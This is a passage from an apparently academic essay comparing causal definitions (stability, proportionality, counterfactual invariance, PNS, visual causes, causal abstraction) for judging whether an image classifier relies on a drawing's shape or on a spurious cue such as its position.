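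The last row reverses the ranking. Smudging matters because the classifier receives only the drawing, even though it changes how well a star's shape shows and not the shape itself. Woodward's solution, as Vasilyeva and colleagues describe it, is to give most weight to circumstances that we regard as normal or important. In a children's drawing game, it may be normal for shapes to appear anywhere in the frame and rare for them to be illegible. In a damaged archive of printed forms, where position is fixed and ink runs, the reverse could be true. Stability therefore makes closeness measurable, but only after somebody has listed the conditions. It also can't distinguish shape from size in this table, because none of the four conditions makes the moons as large as the stars.

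Proportionality requires that changes in the cause correspond to changes in the effect, and that the description of the cause contain no irrelevant detail. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, then "the tile was red" is a better explanation of a peck than "the tile was scarlet". Likewise, "the drawing was in the top right or bottom left" is a better explanation of why the star and moon network answered "star" than "the drawing was in the top right".

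But proportionality is a way to choose between descriptions of one feature. In the training pictures, the two shapes match the two categories perfectly, and so do the two pairs of corners, so proportionality does not break the tie between shape and position.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the idea is sound. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objects that Woodward's account selects explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are nearly empty. The star and moon network can illustrate both problems. If we consider only the top right and top left positions, "top right" matches the answer "star" perfectly, so the standard gives no reason to prefer the pair of corners. If we consider every possible influence, the best fit is "in a star's corner, or subject to anything else that makes the network answer 'star'",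 which is always right and tells us almost nothing.

McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, defends proportionality by requiring a variable's values to cover all the possibilities without overlapping. This excludes a variable whose only values are top right and top left, unless the context rules out the bottom of the picture, so the result depends heavily on context. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, reformulated proportionality to meet such criticisms. Many philosophers had called it ill-defined, and Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation*, describes recent attempts to define it precisely with causal models.

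### Moving the star and keeping the answer

Instead of ranking features, one can put a requirement on the classifier. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write Z for something that should not influence the prediction, and X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had had the value z and all else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

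f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A classifier passes the test if changing a cue Z never changes its answer, except on inputs of zero probability. If Z is the position of a drawing, the classifier passes when moving the drawing never changes its answer, which is the earlier test for reliance on a cue. The test is exact and doesn't need the causal graph.

The test does need someone to name Z, because a network that counts white pixels also passes until someone chooses size as Z. Veitch and colleagues don't claim to remove this dependence. They write that whether an association is spurious is "a problem-specific judgement that must be made by each analyst".

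The test is also hard to run when nobody can produce the altered inputs. One can replace the comedian Adam Sandler with the romantic lead Hugh Grant in a film review, but one cannot rewrite the whole review as if the film had belonged to another genre. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that an invariant classifier must satisfy on ordinary data. The right condition depends on the direction of causation. If the label causes the input, the classifier's predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. If the input causes the label, and Z and the label are related only through a common cause, the predictions must be independent of Z overall.

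The two imperfect cues show how much the choice matters. The table gives the probability that each rule answers "star".

| | Star in star corner | Star in moon corner | Moon in star corner | Moon in moon corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape rule | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Position rule | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Here a program picked the category first, so the right condition compares drawings of the same category. The shape rule satisfies it and the position rule doesn't. But if stars and moons are equally common, the shape rule answers "star" for 93% of the drawings in star corners and 7% of those in moon corners, because most drawings in star corners are stars. Someone who applied the other condition would reject the shape rule because of this difference, even though the difference results from classifying the drawings accurately.

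In the original training set, even the right condition cannot detect the shortcut. Every star was in a star's corner, so there are no stars elsewhere to compare, and the position network satisfies the condition as well as any other network. Veitch and colleagues point out that the conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient, and with training data this lopsided they are uninformative.

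Invariance gives a more limited guarantee about new data than the one usually claimed for causal features, but its conditions are explicit. Suppose the label causes the input, and a shift changes only the non-causal association between Z and the label, while the distribution of labels stays the same. Then the best invariant classifier for the training data is also the best invariant classifier after the shift.

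### Necessary and sufficient features

Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, come closest to giving a feature a numerical score for closeness. They assume that people assigned the labels by looking at the pictures. In this setting, a good feature is one that switches the label on when someone adds it and off when someone removes it. Let Y(Z = z) be the label that a picture would get if the feature Z had the value z. The probability of sufficiency, PS, measures the first half:

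PS = P( Y(Z = z) = y, given that Z ≠ z and Y ≠ y )

The probability of necessity, PN, measures the second half:

PN = P( Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y, given that Z = z and Y = y )

The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS, requires both at once:

PNS = P( Y(Z = z) = y and Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y )

A dog's face scores well on both necessity and sufficiency for the label "dog". The combination "dog's face and four legs" is sufficient but not necessary, because a dog with one leg out of view still gets the label. Grass is not sufficient, because adding it to a picture without a dog doesn't produce the label.

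PNS concerns two versions of the same picture, and nobody can observe what label a person would have given to both under identical conditions. Experiments do give a lower bound:

PNS ≥ P(Y = y | do(Z = z)) − P(Y = y | do(Z ≠ z))

Suppose that a person labels clear drawings by shape and makes a mistake 5% of the time. Redrawing a picture as a star gives the label "star" with probability 0.95, and redrawing it as a moon gives "star" with probability 0.05. The lower bound on PNS for shape is therefore 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. PNS can't exceed 0.95, because each version gets its correct label 95% of the time. It is exactly 0.90 if no drawing would get the label "star" when redrawn as a moon but not when redrawn as a star. In that case, PN and PS are both 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95.

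If the person ignores position, moving the drawings without changing their shapes changes no labels, so PNS for position is 0. It is also 0 for the number of white pixels, as long as a small star still looks like a star. If people apply the cow label to 90% of photographs with grass and 30% of those without, grass is strongly correlated with the label. But painting out the grass changes no labels, so its PNS is also 0.

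This is the desired result for someone who can edit pictures and consult the person who labels them. But if the program picks the category before it draws, no edit to the finished drawing can change the category, so shape and position both score 0 and are tied again. Wang and Jordan exclude such cases by their assumption about where labels come from.

There is also more than one way to edit a feature. For example, one can remove a dog's face from a picture by erasing the dog or by turning its head. Wang and Jordan average over all the pictures that have the new value of the feature, weighted by how often each occurs among pictures of the same overall design, so the score depends on the population of pictures. If most pictures without a dog's face show dogs looking away, people will still label them "dog", and the face will no longer count as necessary.

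On the star and moon training set, this weighting removes shape's advantage over position. Every picture with something in a star's corner shows a star. If "design" leaves the category open, setting position to a star's corner selects only stars, all labelled "star", and setting it to a moon's corner selects only moons. Position therefore scores 1 − 0 = 1, the same as shape. If "design" includes the category, the calculation needs pictures of moons in stars' corners, and the training set has none. Wang and Jordan's theorem about estimating the score from existing data excludes this case because it requires that every value of the feature can occur with every design.

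They turned the bound into a training method and report that, in images and text, it found features that were less spurious than those found by standard methods. They also say the method can miss good features that account for much of the correlation between pixels, because it treats them as part of the design. The outline of a star might be one such feature.

### Visual causes, applied twice

Chalupka and colleagues define the visual cause by the effect of replacing the whole picture, so the definition does not need to specify how to edit a feature. If the behaviour is the label a person gives, the visual cause is shape in the star and moon task and the animal in the cow photographs.

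Position is harder to place in their scheme. They define spurious correlates as coming from hidden influences on both the picture and the behaviour, and a person who labels drawings purely by looking at them is under no such influence. By that definition, position is merely irrelevant, and the drawings have no spurious correlates. The network relied on position because of missing examples, not a hidden cause. The same applies to grass behind a cow if people label the photographs by the animal.

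Their main theorem reduces the number of experiments needed. For almost all distributions of the kind they consider, two pictures that give the same prediction of the behaviour also have the same effect on it. An experimenter can therefore group pictures by their predictions and test one from each group. The star and moon training set has two groups, stars in their corners and moons in theirs. Testing one picture from each would show that the first group gets the label "star" and the second "moon", but this result would be the same whether the label depended on shape or position. A star in a moon's corner belongs to neither group, because the training set contains no such picture.

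The definition is more useful if we apply it to both the person's labels and the network's answers. Chalupka and colleagues mean it to cover people, animals, neurons and robots. Shape is the visual cause of the person's labels, and position is the visual cause of the network's answers. A network has learned the intended rule if these two causes are the same function of the picture. We don't have to name shape, position or size in advance, so a rule based on white pixels also fails this test.

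This approach requires comparing the person's labels with the network's on all pictures, or on a good sample. Even with only 28×28 black-and-white pixels, there are about 10²³⁶ possible pictures, and nearly all of them are noise that a person could not label. When the person and the network are both consistent, the comparison is a check that they agree on every picture in a chosen set. Causal reasoning then helps to choose the set, for instance by giving a reason to include stars in the corners where moons usually appear.

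Definitions for single pictures need a similar choice. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) treat a feature or set of features as a cause of a classifier's answer if changing it would change the answer, possibly with some other features held at their actual values, and if no part of it is superfluous. An explanation must also guarantee the answer across a specified set of contexts. Suppose a classifier answers "star" only when both shape and position indicate a star. If the contexts include drawings in every corner, the explanation has to mention both features. If they include only drawings in the corners that indicate a star, shape alone is a complete explanation, and it doesn't warn the user that position matters.

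### Matching a network to a causal model

All these tests treat the network as a closed box. Causal abstraction, which Cao and Yamins's account of good models drew on, also looks inside. It asks whether a simple causal model describes the network's computation, in the sense that interventions on the one correspond to interventions on the other. In its most common form, the procedure is:

1. Write down a causal model of the intended rule, for example picture → shape → answer, with no arrow from position to the answer.
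2. Choose some units in the network as the counterpart of "shape".
3. Run the network on one drawing, but replace the activity of those units with the activity they have for a second drawing. Let the rest of the network finish the computation.
4. Check the answer against the model, which predicts the category of the second drawing's shape.

The share of correct predictions over many pairs of drawings measures how well the model fits.

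Suppose that the first drawing is a moon in a moon's corner and the second is a star in a star's corner. If the answer changes to "star", the chosen units may carry either shape or position. If the second drawing is instead a star in a moon's corner, the shape model predicts "star" and a rival position model predicts "moon". So this test, too, needs pictures that break the training arrangement. It adds to the behavioural tests some evidence about pictures that nobody has tried. If the answer depends only on a few units, and these carry only shape, position cannot influence it.

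The match can also be too easy to find. If researchers are allowed to transform the units' activity in any way before comparing it with the model, a sufficiently complicated transformation can do the classifying itself. Bowers's group had the same worry about experiments that feed brain activity into a network. A good match also doesn't show that the model's rule is a good one. The star and moon network would fit "picture → position → answer" very well. Causal abstraction can establish that a network follows a given rule, but researchers have to get the rule from another source.

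### What a person has to supply

Each of these definitions leaves something different unspecified, and each gives a clear answer for the stars and moons once someone specifies it.

| Definition | What a person must supply | Does it favour shape when a program picks the category? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the graph | The graph, and how finely to divide it | No, it gives a tie |
| Stability | The conditions that may change, and their importance | Yes, if corners change more than legibility does |
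| Proportionality | The possible values of each variable | No, it gives a tie |
| Counterfactual invariance | The feature that should not matter | Yes, for someone who names position |
| Necessity and sufficiency | The permitted edits, and someone to label the results | No, both features score 0 |
| Visual cause | The behaviour to explain, and the pictures to test | It does not apply, because the label comes first |
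| Causal abstraction | A causal model of the intended rule | Yes, for someone who supplies the shape model |

Other approaches need similar help. The standards researchers use to call a cue spurious require someone to specify the task. Richens and Everitt's procedure for recovering a causal graph from a robust agent starts from a known list of variables, whatever the procedure's error bound.

This fits the view of Geirhos and colleagues that people mostly can't formalise the intended rule for a complex problem, so machine learning has to estimate it from examples. As a claim about writing down rules, this is hard to dispute. One could define a five-pointed star by the ten corners of its outline, but nobody has a formula for how a cow looks from every side when a fence half hides it.

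None of the more successful definitions includes such a formula, though. Counterfactual invariance specifies one thing that the rule must ignore. PNS and the visual cause rely on a person to judge each case, who can recognise a cow without being able to define one. The pessimism about formal rules therefore doesn't apply to formal tests, at least for a particular cue. We can test whether a classifier departs from a rule that no one can write down, just as a native speaker can catch grammatical mistakes without being able to state the grammar.

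This objection is stronger against a complete test. A list of features that should not matter can always be extended, as position and then size show even in this tiny example. The labeler's judgment is a reliable standard only for pictures that people can judge, and it is the wrong standard for signs of disease that no doctor uses. Tests that edit the X-ray don't help with those signs either if the label is the illness itself. Stability is then the most useful of the definitions here that rank features, because researchers can check whether a sign accompanies the illness across hospitals.

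The statement "shape is closer to the label than position" can therefore be made exact, but only relative to a set of drawings, a set of permitted edits and a person whose labels count as correct. It can then mean that edits to shape change the label more often than edits to position do. If the person wants the drawings sorted by corner, position is closer to the label under the same definition.
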